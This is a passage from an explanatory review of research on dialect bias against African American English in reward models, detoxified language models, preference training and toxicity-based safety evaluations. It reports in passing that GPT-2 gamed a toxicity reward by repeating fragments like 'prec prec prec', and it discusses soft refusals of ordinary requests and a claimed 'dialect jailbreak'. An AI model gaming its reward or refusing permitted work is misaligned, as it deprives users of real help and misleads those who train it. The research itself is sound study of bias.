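A reward model gets a RewardBench item right if it scores the better reply above the worse one. When Mire and colleagues translated the prompt and both replies into African American English, accuracy fell for all 17 models, by 1 to 7 percentage points and by 4 on average. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

In one item, the question is "Can you tell me how to kill the lights in my room?" The better reply explains how to use the switch, and the worse one refuses to help. One reward model scored the explanation higher in SAE but the refusal higher in AAE. The translation left the question unchanged, so the new wording of the replies must have caused the reversal. The AAE explanation begins, "Sure, it is a few waz to tun off the lights".

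Other errors went in the opposite direction. On a request for a partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model correctly scored a refusal above the reply "1234" in SAE, but scored "1234" higher after translation into African American English. In three of the eight examples Mire and colleagues published, the reward model switched to preferring a harmful reply, and in three others it switched to a bare or needless refusal. These examples were hand-picked, but they suggest that translation made the models less reliable on safety questions without making them consistently stricter.

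The examples also suggest a simple cause. In four of the eight, the worse reply is so short that translation changed only one word or, as with "1234", nothing. The better replies are longer and contain more altered words. A reward model that lowers the score slightly for each altered word would make these mistakes even if it interpreted the AAE perfectly.

#### How large were the score gaps?

Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of matching SAE and AAE texts directly. They reported each gap as an effect size, the average difference divided by a standard deviation, so that models with different scoring scales can be compared. On the translated RewardBench texts, every model scored the SAE texts higher, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03.

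The models showed no such agreement on the human-written pairs. Effect sizes ranged from 0.34 in favour of SAE to 0.65 in favour of AAE. The three largest gaps in favour of AAE came from models trained with direct preference optimisation. Of the 12 standalone reward models, five favoured SAE, five favoured AAE and two showed no significant difference.

The most useful test for predicting the effects of training kept the prompt fixed. Given an AAE prompt, all 17 models scored the SAE version of a reply higher on average than the AAE version, with effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85. If the score differences are normally distributed and the effect size is their mean divided by their standard deviation, the SAE reply scores higher in about 63% of pairs at the low end of that range and about 80% at the high end.

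With an SAE prompt, the effect sizes were 0.39 to 0.96. The average across models was 0.62 for SAE prompts and 0.57 for AAE prompts, so SAE replies kept nearly all of their advantage when the user wrote in AAE. (Whether a chatbot *should* answer in the user's dialect is a separate question.)

These effect sizes do not show how far training would shift a chatbot towards SAE, which depends partly on the gap in reward points.

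### The 2026 test of ten reward models

In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) looked for dialect differences at several stages of building a language model. The study used ten reward models from three developers, ranging from 3 to 70 billion parameters. None of them were among the 17 from 2025.

For the main test, Elle used about 1,200 reasoning problems from ReDial, a benchmark for which AAE speakers rewrote SAE problems in AAE. Each reward model scored the same correct answer twice, once after the SAE problem and once after the AAE version. Of the ten models, five gave significantly higher scores after the SAE problem, three gave significantly higher scores after the AAE version, and two showed no significant gap.

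The direction also depended on the type of problem:

| Type of problem | Average gap in points (positive means SAE scored higher) |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Maths | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

Elle describes these effects as small, at most 0.25 in standardised terms, but that limit applies to the task averages across all ten models. Individual models can have larger gaps, which offset each other in the average when some favour SAE and others favour AAE. For one Skywork model built on Qwen, the reported test statistic of 14.42 for 1,200 problems implies an effect size of $14.42/\sqrt{1200} \approx 0.42$. The averages in points also give more weight to models that score on a wide scale.

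In a second test, Elle scored single tokens as answers to the same question about the greatest thing ever. Some tokens, such as "wanna" and "lil", appeared only in the AAE texts, and others, such as "Calculate" and "regardless", appeared only in the SAE texts. Nine of the ten models gave the AAE-only tokens higher scores on average, and the tenth showed almost no gap. The average effect size was 0.24 in favour of AAE.

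This result shows that the models do not give every word associated with AAE a low score. But the words in the two groups have different meanings. "Calculate" is a poor answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, and a reward model could score it low for that reason alone. The token test therefore provides little evidence about how a reward model would score the same sentence in two dialects.

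### Why do the two studies disagree?

They mostly measured different things. The table shows which texts each test changed, and whether a gap would affect training.

| Test | Prompt | Reply | Would a gap affect training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mire and colleagues, accuracy | Changes | Both replies change | Yes, because a different reply wins |
| Mire and colleagues, translated pairs | Probably changes | Changes | Partly |
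| Mire and colleagues, human-written pairs | Blank | Changes | Yes, if the gap remains with a real prompt |
| Mire and colleagues, fixed prompt | Stays the same | Changes | Yes |
| Elle, reasoning problems | Changes | Stays the same | Not if the gap is the same for every reply |
| Elle, single tokens | Stays the same | Changes, and so does its meaning | Yes, but it may not be about dialect |

Mire and colleagues do not state which dialect the prompts were in when they compared the translated pairs. If the prompts had stayed in SAE, the results should match the fixed-prompt test with SAE prompts. The results differ (one model's effect size is 1.03 in one test and 0.86 in the other), so the prompts probably changed dialect too.

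Both studies could be right about the same reward model. Here are invented scores for one reply in two dialects:

| User's prompt | SAE reply | AAE reply |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| AAE | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Elle's main test compares the two scores in the "SAE reply" column and finds that the reply scores 0.2 points higher when the prompt is in AAE. The fixed-prompt test compares the scores within a row and finds that the SAE reply scores 0.4 points higher. Training would push a chatbot towards the SAE reply, because every reply to the AAE prompt gets the same extra 0.2 points, so they don't change which reply scores higher.

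A gap that varied from reply to reply would not cancel out. Elle could have tested for such a gap by also scoring a wrong answer to each version of a problem. If the correct answer outscored the wrong one by less in AAE, training on AAE prompts would teach the language model less about answering correctly.

The 2025 study by Mire and colleagues has the same gap. The most realistic test would use an AAE prompt and two SAE replies, one better than the other. The study scored SAE replies to AAE prompts but did not report how often the better reply scored higher.

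The studies also used different models and texts. Nobody has run both tests on the same reward models, so some of the disagreement may come from the change from chat replies to reasoning problems, or from older models to newer ones.

### Are the translations to blame?

Some of the translated text in the 2025 study does not look like anything a person would write. One reply turns "diversity" into "divusity" and "inclusive" into "inclusify". Another reads, "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5." If reward models scored such text lower only because it is strange, they would not consistently penalize AAE written by people. Results for the human-written pairs differed between models, which fits this explanation.

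However, the human-written pairs also differ from the translated ones in that they are mostly tweets, which the reward models were not trained to score, and have no prompts. Mire and colleagues think these differences explain part of the contrast, and suggest having AAE speakers write new pairs in the form of prompts and replies.

Some evidence also suggests that artificial AAE makes bias look smaller. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) cites earlier research on this, and reports a strong bias towards SAE in tests that started from real AAE tweets. The study tested six language models with 14 to 70 billion parameters by giving them the first part of a tweet and comparing the probabilities they assigned to an SAE ending and an AAE ending with the same meaning. All six assigned higher probabilities to the SAE endings overall, even when the first part was in AAE.

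These were ordinary language models, so the result does not show how a reward model would score the endings. Gemini 3 Flash, also a language model, wrote the SAE versions, and other language models may assign a higher probability to model-written text than to a tweet in any dialect. SAE versions written by people would make a fairer comparison.

#### Do reward models just dislike odd spelling?

Reward models make more mistakes when wording changes slightly. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, altered RewardBench items in 28 ways, including typos, paraphrases and extra punctuation, and checked whether reward models still scored the better reply higher. One model they trained in the standard way got 84.6% of the safety items right before the changes and 75.3% afterwards. Some changes to the safety items were meant to provoke harmful answers, but paraphrasing alone lowered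 accuracy on these items by 11.8 points, compared with 5 points on ordinary chat items.

Those paraphrases contained no AAE, yet they lowered accuracy by more than the 4-point average drop in Mire and colleagues' study. The models and the exact sets of items differ, and the language model that wrote the paraphrases may have changed some meanings. Still, the drop in accuracy on AAE could reflect a general weakness with reworded text, which would affect AAE speakers without being specific to their dialect. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) also reports large drops in accuracy after minor edits, which included typos at realistic rates.

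This weakness does not by itself explain why all 17 models scored translated replies lower when the prompt stayed the same, because rewording could raise scores as easily as lower them. But a reward model may have learned to score misspelled replies lower, which is reasonable for a chatbot, and may treat "tun" and "waz" as misspellings. That would lower the score of almost any reply that PhonATe had changed.

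Researchers could separate the effect of spelling from that of dialect by adding random typos to SAE replies, as Kim and colleagues did for image filters. Neither reward-model study did this. Elle ran a similar check on language models solving the reasoning problems. AAE lowered their accuracy by about 3.1 points, while typos, odd capitals and translation into other languages lowered it by at most 1.2 points. Unfamiliar spelling therefore explained little of the drop from AAE, but typos may affect reward models differently.

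Applying only the grammar rules would be another useful check. Mire and colleagues translated grammar before spelling, but reported results only for texts with both changes. Grammar may well matter on its own. In the study of six language models, the leaning towards SAE was strongest for sentence patterns such as "ain't nobody", where the only unusual spelling is "ain't".

### Scarce AAE and inherited preferences

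Mire and colleagues suggest that the fall in accuracy may be partly due to how little AAE the reward models' preference data contained. They found public training data for 13 of the 17 models and scored samples of it with the dialect-alignment classifier. The average probability of AAE was between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.39 for the human-written AAE texts. Because the figures vary so little across models, they can't be used to test whether a model trained on more AAE would do better.

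The scarcity of African American English (AAE) in the training comparisons is a plausible cause of unreliable scores, but it does not explain why scores tend to be higher for Standard American English. With few comparisons that include AAE, a reward model also has few examples from which to learn a penalty for it. The bias may instead come from the language model on which developers build the reward model.

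Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, provide the best evidence that reward models inherit preferences from the language models they are built on. They asked ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every word or word fragment in each model's vocabulary as an answer. Compared with models built on Google's Gemma, those built on Meta's Llama tended to rank words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher and words about relationships, such as "love", lower. The probabilities that the original language models gave these words differed in the same way.

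The researchers then trained their own reward models, one from Llama and one from Gemma, on identical preference data. The difference between the two was largest at the start of training and narrowed until about a third of the way through. In runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more to remove most of the difference. For a third family, Qwen, 100,000 pairs were not enough to close the gap with Llama or Gemma.

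Christian and colleagues did not test dialect, but their findings suggest how a preference for SAE could arise. Language models generally predict AAE less well than SAE. In Elle's tests of nine language models that had not yet been trained as assistants, a token of AAE was on average about 1.75 times less probable than a token of the matching SAE text. If some of this difference carries over into lower reward scores, a reward model could prefer SAE even if nobody rated AAE replies lower. Preference data with almost no AAE would then do little to correct this.

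A rough comparison of Mire and colleagues' figures is consistent with the starting language model affecting how strongly a reward model favours SAE replies. Two of the reward models they tested are listed as trained on the same preference data but were built on different language models. With an AAE prompt, the effect size in favour of SAE replies was 0.75 for the one built on Mistral and 0.34 for the one built on Gemma. Two others, both built on Llama 3 and listed as trained on nearly the same data as each other, had effect sizes of 0.60 and 0.58.

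But the Mistral-based model is also nearly three times as large as the Gemma-based one, and size may matter too. In the InternLM family, a reward model with about 2 billion parameters had an effect size of 0.42, and one with about 19 billion had an effect size of 0.69. These are too few comparisons to separate the effect of size from that of other differences between the models.

One of Elle's results is also evidence against the idea that reward models inherit a fixed reaction to dialect from the model they are built on. The AI institute Ai2 built one reward model on the original Llama 3.1 8B and another on the version that Meta had trained to follow instructions. The first scored answers 0.41 points higher when the problem was written in SAE, and the second scored them 0.19 points higher when it was written in AAE. Training after the first stage can therefore reverse a reaction to dialect.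 This result concerns the dialect of the prompt, though, so reward models could still inherit a preference for SAE *replies*.

Reward models may consistently score African American English (AAE) lower because they inherit bias and are trained on little AAE. This explains the consistently lower scores better than the lack of AAE alone, but it hasn't been tested. A simpler explanation, that reward models treat the spellings in the translated text as mistakes, fits the fixed-prompt results about as well.

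### What does this say about harmlessness?

The reward models in both studies score the overall quality of a reply, and harmlessness is only part of that score. RewardBench includes safety items, but Mire and colleagues did not report them separately. Elle used only reasoning problems. The lower scores for AAE replies could therefore reflect what the models score as good writing rather than harmfulness.

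That would still matter to a user who wants replies in AAE, but it would not show that a reward model treats AAE as offensive, as toxicity classifiers often do. To test for that, researchers could take a reward model trained only on harmlessness comparisons and have it score harmless replies to safety prompts in both dialects. They could also run a toxicity classifier on the same pairs. If the classifier's errors predicted which AAE replies lost the most reward, the two models would probably share a bias. Repeating the 2025 study takes fewer than 50 hours on a graphics processor, so cost is not much of an obstacle.

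Developers who use a language model as the judge would need to test it separately. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that language models gave the writers of AAE tweets lower ratings for positive traits, and that the bias grew when the models compared texts in the two dialects side by side. A judge that picks the better of two replies also sees both at once, whereas a standalone reward model scores each reply on its own.

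Toxicity classifiers' main mistake is treating casual swearing as abuse, and the existing results give little sign that reward models have learned to do the same. Reward models scored RewardBench replies lower when they were translated into AAE, even though the published examples contain no swear words. The human-written AAE came mostly from tweets, where casual swearing is more common. If reward models had learned to treat swearing as abuse, they should penalise AAE more clearly there than in the translated replies. Instead, more models favoured the AAE version than the SAE version. However, the SAE rewordings may have kept some of the same swear words, which would hide such a penalty.

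## What happens to language models trained on these signals?

In 2021 experiments that used toxicity classifiers, or the labels they were trained on, to make language models less toxic, the models' performance fell more on AAE than on SAE. Those models were small by current standards. There is less evidence about chatbots trained on preference data. This training does not seem to remove language models' unfavourable judgements of AAE speakers, and it may strengthen them. A 2026 test of refusals found almost no difference between instructions in AAE and plain instructions in SAE.

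A model can lose the ability to write or understand AAE, refuse AAE speakers more often, or judge them more harshly, and it can have any one of these problems without the others. A biased harmlessness reward would directly explain why a model stops writing AAE. It would explain extra refusals only if the user's dialect changed how the reward ranked an answer against a refusal. It does not explain harsher judgements well, because language models already make them before any reward training.

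### Detoxifying GPT-2

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 medium, an early OpenAI language model. All four relied on Civil Comments, a large set of online comments with toxicity labels:

- Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) continues the model's training on comments labelled non-toxic.
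- Plug and play language models (PPLM) use a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activations as it writes.
- GeDi uses a second, smaller language model to estimate which next words would keep the text non-toxic, and makes those words more probable.
- Filtering has the model write ten continuations and keeps the one that a classifier rates least toxic.

To find out how this affected AAE, the researchers measured perplexity, which shows how badly a language model predicts a text that someone else wrote. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it is

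$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right).$$

A model that gave every token a probability of 1 in 50 would have a perplexity of 50. Lower perplexity is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the model's loss per token, so adding 0.7 to the loss roughly doubles the perplexity.

The test texts were Groenwold and colleagues' paired tweets. Even before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the AAE tweets. GeDi has a setting, $\omega$, that controls the strength of detoxification, and as Xu and colleagues raised it, the ratio climbed to almost 400. A typical AAE token went from being a third as probable as an SAE token to being about one four-hundredth as probable. (Raising $\omega$ works much like lowering $\beta$ in the reward formula, since both let the score outweigh the original model.)

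The figure of 400 depends heavily on GeDi's strength setting. At the default strength, perplexities became nearly infinite, so the researchers used a hundredth of the default for their main comparison. But the gap also widened with stronger detoxification in the other methods whose strength they varied. Detoxification also did more damage on tweets that mentioned minority identities, such as "gay" or "Muslim". PPLM multiplied perplexity by 4.3 on these tweets and by 2.1 on non-toxic SAE tweets.

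Xu and colleagues also had the models continue the first halves of 50 AAE tweets and 50 SAE tweets, because perplexity does not measure how well a model writes. Crowdworkers, three per pair, compared each detoxified continuation with one from the original GPT-2. The workers found the detoxified text less toxic but usually worse in other ways. More than 80% preferred the original model to GeDi for staying on topic, and the workers preferred the original for fluency over every method except DAPT.

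The detoxified models did worse on AAE prompts than on SAE prompts for topic, fluency and style. The drop was largest for topic, where workers preferred GeDi's continuation only half as often on AAE prompts as on SAE ones. In one example, a tweet describes confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman. GeDi continued the SAE version with the grammatical but unfinished "so I said that she shouldn't wear", and the AAE version with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

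The crowdworkers came from Mechanical Turk, where few workers speak AAE, so their ratings of AAE style and fluency deserve some caution. Nonsense like the GeDi example is easier to recognise, whatever dialect the reader speaks.

Xu and colleagues attribute the greater damage in AAE to the labels. Annotators had marked AAE as toxic too often, so a model that learned to avoid text labeled toxic also learned to avoid AAE. This is plausible, but another cause could produce the same result. The training texts were comments and the test texts were tweets, and the researchers accept that this mismatch explains some of the damage in both dialects. If AAE tweets differ more from the comments than SAE tweets do, further training on the comments would hurt AAE more even with perfect labels. All four methods used the same comments, so comparing them cannot separate these causes. A copy of GPT-2 trained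 on comments chosen without regard to toxicity would have helped to separate them.

### Filtering the text before training

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, filtered the training data instead of correcting a finished model. They used Perspective API to remove C4 documents that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 for toxicity, then trained language models with 1.4 billion parameters on the rest. These thresholds kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents in C4, which the word list had already filtered.

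The researchers then measured loss on tweets that the dialect-alignment classifier had rated at least 80% likely to be AAE or white-aligned. The model trained without the extra filter had a loss of 5.53 per token on AAE tweets and 4.77 on white-aligned ones. That difference of 0.76 means its perplexity was about 2.1 times as high on AAE tweets. Filtering raised the loss on both groups of tweets, but more on AAE. Welbl and colleagues show the size of these increases only in a chart, but Xu and colleagues found an effect in the same direction using different methods.

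These tweets were not matched for meaning, so some of the original difference of 0.76 may reflect topic or spelling. Welbl and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing each filtered model with the unfiltered one on the same tweets.

Their other results suggest how the classifier's bias got into the model. The strictest filter raised loss by 0.17 on the C4 documents with the lowest toxicity scores and by 0.9 on those that scored 0.5 or more. Perspective API scored 27.9% of the AAE tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the white-aligned tweets. If tweets behave like C4 documents, the filtered models would do worse on AAE because more of it resembles text that the filter removed. Some of the high-scoring AAE tweets may have been abusive, but a filter that wrongly flags friendly AAE would also make the model worse at friendly AAE.

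### Why normal perplexity is not reassuring

A large rise in perplexity on AAE is good evidence of damage, but a small rise does not rule out bias. Welbl and colleagues prove this for a filter that checks a model's finished texts. Suppose that the filter accepts a text $x$ with probability $c(x)$, and that this probability is never lower than some small number $\epsilon$. If a rejected text is replaced by a fresh attempt until one passes, the probability of ending up with $x$ is

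$$p_{\text{filtered}}(x) = \frac{p(x)\,c(x)}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the average chance of acceptance. Since $Z$ is at most 1 and $c(x)$ is at least $\epsilon$, the new probability is at least $\epsilon\, p(x)$. For a text of $n$ tokens, the loss per token therefore rises by no more than

$$\frac{1}{n}\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}.$$

Suppose a filter accepts AAE once in 100 million attempts and accepts everything else. Users of the filtered model would almost never see AAE. Yet the loss on a 100-token AAE text would rise by at most 0.18 per token, which would increase perplexity by about 20%. On a 20-token tweet, it could rise by up to 0.92 per token, so this kind of bias is easier to detect with short texts.

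Reward training can hide a change in the same way. In the earlier example, a gap of 0.20 in reward cut the probability of an AAE reply from 50% to about 12%. If the reply is 100 tokens long, its loss rises by only about 0.014 per token and its perplexity by about 1.4%. A developer who checked only perplexity on AAE text would probably dismiss that as noise. A better test would be to count how often the model writes AAE when a user wants it.

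### Rewarding a model for low toxicity

Faal and colleagues knew of both 2021 papers and tried to make their toxicity classifier fairer before using it as a reward. They trained it to recognise toxicity and, at the same time, to identify kinds of toxicity and mentions of gender, religion, race and sexual orientation. Recognising identity terms separately was meant to make the classifier less likely to treat them as signs of abuse. They then used its toxicity score, with a KL penalty, to train the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2.

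The training sharply reduced toxicity, as measured by Perspective API. The researchers had each model continue Wikipedia sentences about people from different groups, generating 20 continuations per sentence. The share of sentences about African Americans with at least one toxic continuation fell from 44.7% to 1.8%. For European Americans it fell from 37.4% to 1.8%, so the difference between the two groups almost disappeared.

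This does not show that the fairer classifier was responsible. Once a model produces hardly any toxic text, the amount can't differ much between groups. Faal and colleagues compared their classifier with a simpler one on overall accuracy, but did not train a second language model with the simpler classifier as its reward.

They also did not test dialect. Their sentences mention African Americans but are in the English of Wikipedia, and none of the classifier's extra tasks involved recognising AAE. A classifier can learn that "Black" is a harmless word and still misclassify "his ass". Their perplexity figures can't show a loss of AAE either, because they describe text that the models wrote. Xu and colleagues could detect such a loss because they measured perplexity on tweets that people wrote.

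The experiment shows how easily a toxicity reward can ruin a model without a KL penalty. When the researchers removed the penalty, the model earned its reward by repeating harmless fragments such as "prec prec prec".

### Do preference-trained models judge AAE speakers worse?

Sociolinguists have long played people the same passage in two accents and asked them to rate the speakers. Any difference in the ratings must come from the accent. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted this test for language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They gave a model texts in AAE and SAE and compared how it described the speakers. The prompts did not mention race, so unfavourable descriptions of the AAE speaker are a sign of covert bias. To measure overt bias, researchers name the person's race in the prompt instead.

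*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) reports that the models in Hofmann and colleagues' study described African Americans more favourably when a prompt named their race than when only dialect signalled it. The contrast was especially strong in newer models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which described Black people in bland or positive terms but still associated AAE with negative traits.

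Those finished models differ in size, training text and much else, so comparing them cannot show what human feedback changed. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) therefore did the training themselves. They started with Llama 3 8B, a Meta language model not yet trained as an assistant, and used the public version of Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

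They tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), a related method called ORPO, and RLOO. In RLOO, the model writes several replies, a separate reward model scores them, and training compares each score with the average of the others.

To measure covert bias, Barnhart and colleagues put a tweet into a sentence such as "A person who says ... is" and recorded the probability of a trait, such as "lazy" or "brilliant", as the next word. For matching tweets $x_i$ in AAE and $y_i$ in SAE, the score for a trait $t$ is

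$$q(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(t \mid x_i)}{p(t \mid y_i)}.$$

A positive score means the model associates the trait more with AAE. The researchers used a similar formula for tweets without matching meanings and averaged the two results. They also repeated the test with occupations.

The last two columns of the table are differences between scores. A higher number means the model links AAE more strongly with unfavourable traits than with favourable ones, or with low-prestige jobs than with high-prestige ones.

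| Model | Unfavourable traits | Favourable traits | Unfavourable minus favourable | Low-prestige minus high-prestige jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.353 | 0.230 | 0.123 | 0.103 |
| Llama 3 with DPO | 0.551 | 0.238 | 0.313 | 0.432 |
| Llama 3 with ORPO | 0.606 | 0.371 | 0.235 | 0.118 |
| Llama 3 with RLOO | 0.426 | 0.281 | 0.145 | 0.110 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 0.152 | −0.029 | 0.181 | 0.159 |

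Before any preference training, Llama 3 associated AAE with unfavourable traits. Its score of 0.353 means these traits were about 42% more probable after an AAE tweet than after an SAE one. The model also associated AAE with favourable traits, though less strongly, and it had little association between traits in the middle and either dialect.

Barnhart and colleagues found that all three training methods strengthened the association between AAE and unfavourable traits. DPO raised it from 42% to about 73%, while barely changing the association with favourable traits. High-prestige jobs were 5% less probable following AAE before DPO and about 29% less probable after it. They describe the effects as "only marginal" because the overall pattern stayed the same, but the figures are more worrying than that description suggests. They also acknowledge that preference training can sometimes amplify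 covert bias.

Llama 3 Instruct, the version that Meta trained much more extensively as an assistant, had the lowest score for unfavourable traits. But its score for favourable traits also fell, and the difference between the two scores was larger than in the original model. A lower score for unfavourable traits does not by itself mean that a model treats the dialects more equally.

Overt bias did not improve much either. When prompts named a race instead of quoting a tweet, the difference between unfavourable and favourable traits was 0.176 in the original Llama 3 and 0.178 in the Instruct version. DPO raised the difference to 0.243, and ORPO reversed it. These figures are unreliable because the prompts used only eight racial labels, such as "Black" and "Caucasian". Still, they don't show the consistent reduction in overt bias from human feedback that Hofmann and colleagues' results suggested.

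#### How much can this experiment show?

The study by Barnhart and colleagues shows less than its range of methods suggests, because some of the training hardly worked. They scored 1,000 replies from each model with two public reward models. DPO closed about a quarter of the gap in scores between Llama 3 and Llama 3 Instruct. ORPO and RLOO left one reward model's average score almost unchanged and lowered the other's. If training barely changed the quality of the replies, its small effect on bias is not very informative.

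DPO, the only method that clearly improved the replies, also produced the largest differences in the table's last two columns. But one successful run is not enough to show that better preference training makes covert bias worse. The researchers also used LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights, and full training might have had different effects.

Developers also usually train a model on examples of good replies before using preference data, as Ouyang and colleagues did. When Barnhart and colleagues added this step, DPO changed the trait scores much less, by an average of 0.053 for matching tweets, compared with 0.175 without it. The DPO results in the table come from a model trained without this step, so the effect in practice may be smaller.

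#### Training on AAE conversations

Barnhart and colleagues also tested whether the bias came from a lack of AAE in training. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo translate 74,806 examples from the preference data into AAE, and trained Llama 3 on them with DPO. The overall pattern of bias remained, although the average score across all traits moved towards AAE, by 0.157 for tweets with matching meanings and 0.257 for tweets without. A mixture of translated and original examples had a smaller effect.

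Those averages combine favourable and unfavourable traits, so they do not show whether the model's associations with AAE speakers became more favourable. GPT-3.5's translations into AAE may also have been unnatural, as with other automatic translations.

A more basic problem is that the translation put both replies in each pair into AAE. As with the labellers' penalty $d$, any preference for one dialect cancels out when both replies use it. The translated data could make the model more familiar with AAE, but could not teach it that an AAE reply is as good as an SAE one. The original data has the same limitation, because nearly all its pairs are presumably in SAE. Neither run is a good test of what a harmlessness reward with a dialect penalty would do.

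### Do chatbots refuse AAE speakers more?

Haq and Saldías asked two open models, Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-8B, to complete 2,219 sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. They varied only the instruction before each sentence. Some instructions were in SAE and stated the user's race, sex and job, as in "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". Others left out these details and were in SAE, AAE or Singlish, a variety of English from Singapore. The AAE instruction began, "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this".

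The researchers report a "dialect jailbreak", in which dialect makes a model much less likely to refuse. Qwen never refused, so this claim rests on Gemma alone. It also depends on comparing the instructions in dialect with the ones that state a profile:

| Instruction | Soft refusals by Gemma |
|---|---|
| SAE, user says he is Black | 630 |
| AAE, no profile | 116 |
| SAE, no profile | 95 |
| Singlish, no profile | 16 |

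Gemma refused less often when the user wrote in AAE than when he said in SAE that he was Black. It refused about 5% of the time when he wrote in AAE and about 4% when he wrote in SAE and gave no profile, a difference of 21 refusals that could be due to chance.

The profiles seem to have caused most of the soft refusals. Haq and Saldías counted 1,705, so the two conditions missing from the table, in which the user said he was White or Singaporean, must account for the other 848. Users who stated any of the three profiles received far more soft refusals on average than users who stated none, though Black users received the most.

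Few of these refusals had much to do with safety. Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 failures were outright refusals. Many of the soft refusals, which are evasive replies such as asking the user for the full prompt, may have occurred because an incomplete Wikipedia sentence can easily look like a prompt cut off by mistake. These replies would still annoy a user, but a biased harmlessness reward is not the obvious cause.

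Answer quality was also similar. Haq and Saldías used BERTScore to measure how closely each reply matched the original Wikipedia text in meaning. Replies to the AAE instruction scored about 0.003 lower than replies to plain SAE, a statistically significant but tiny difference. They were also slightly more negative about the people they described, by about 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The models had little AAE to interpret in this test because the sentence they had to complete was always in SAE. In Elle's study, by contrast, language models lost accuracy when the whole reasoning problem was in AAE. The single AAE instruction in this test was also artificial and contained the garbled phrase "hit with a me a quick lil'", which may have confused the models for reasons unrelated to dialect.

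The test also left out the requests most likely to expose a biased harmlessness reward, such as those with casual swearing or ambiguous phrases. A chatbot that refuses "How do I beat his ass at chess?" might still answer a polite request for one sentence about anarchism. The low refusal rate for AAE is encouraging, but it only covers simple requests.

### Which of these problems would a biased reward explain?

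A reward that penalises AAE replies would make a chatbot write less AAE, but not necessarily make it worse at understanding AAE. Reward training changes the probabilities of the model's replies and does not directly train it to predict users' messages. Understanding could still suffer as a side effect, since a model uses the same weights to read and to write. Xu et al. and Welbl et al. tested DAPT and filtered pretraining, which change the texts a model learns to predict and so can weaken its knowledge of AAE more directly. Their results are therefore better evidence about classifiers and filtered text than about reward models.

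The same distinction matters when diagnosing a finished chatbot. If it understands a question in AAE but avoids answering in AAE when asked to, the reward is a plausible cause. If it misunderstands the question, a lack of AAE in the pretraining data is a more likely cause.

Extra refusals are harder to attribute. A reward model that misreads AAE questions could cause them, as in the chess example, but so could a separate filter that blocks messages before the chatbot sees them, or a chatbot that does not understand the question. A user could not tell these causes apart. Haq and Saldías ran the models on their own computers, which avoids the hidden filters that commercial services may add. Their results give no reason to think that Gemma's reward caused extra refusals for the requests they tested.

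Harsh judgements of AAE speakers are the effect that a biased reward explains least convincingly. Llama 3 linked AAE with unfavourable traits before preference training, so the link must have come mainly from the text it was trained on before then. The DPO run suggests that preference training might strengthen the link, but that run included no measurement of bias against AAE in the preference data.

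Human feedback may also miss this kind of bias because preference labellers compare two replies to the same user. They can reject an openly racist reply. But suppose a chatbot suggests jobs as a cleaner to someone who writes in AAE, and jobs as a manager to someone with the same experience who writes in SAE. Each list may look helpful and harmless by itself, and the unfairness appears only when someone compares the two. That would explain why human feedback could make a model more careful about naming race while leaving its covert bias in place.

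## Do safety evaluations repeat the classifiers' error?

Evaluations that use a toxicity classifier as the judge can repeat its error. In a 2021 experiment, Perspective API rated language models' continuations of African American English (AAE) tweets toxic more often than their continuations of white-aligned tweets, while human raters saw almost no difference. A model judged this way can look safer simply because it writes less AAE. If a similar classifier was also used to train the model, the evaluation is unlikely to reveal the bias.

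Guard models and language models used as judges are likely to replace Perspective API, and several of them often misclassify reclaimed slurs as abuse. No study appears to have measured their false positive rates on everyday AAE written by its speakers.

### How a toxicity score became a safety metric

A common test of whether a language model writes abuse is RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark that Gehman and colleagues released in 2020. It holds 100,000 snippets of English web text, each labelled toxic or non-toxic. The model under test continues each snippet 25 times, for 20 tokens each time, and Perspective API scores every continuation. Welbl and colleagues, who used the benchmark in their detoxification experiments, describe its two measures:

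- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all the snippets.
- Probability of toxicity is the share of snippets with at least one continuation that scores above 0.5.

Taking the worst of 25 continuations magnifies a classifier's mistakes. If the classifier wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless continuations, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one flag is

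$$1-(1-f)^{25}.$$

Suppose $f$ is 1% for SAE and 2% for AAE. A model that never wrote anything toxic would still get a probability of toxicity of 22% in SAE and 40% in AAE. In practice, a classifier's mistakes tend to cluster on particular prompts, which would lower both figures.

The 20-token limit also causes errors because it can cut a longer word short and leave "ass" at the end of a continuation. Welbl and colleagues warn that this can trigger a classifier.

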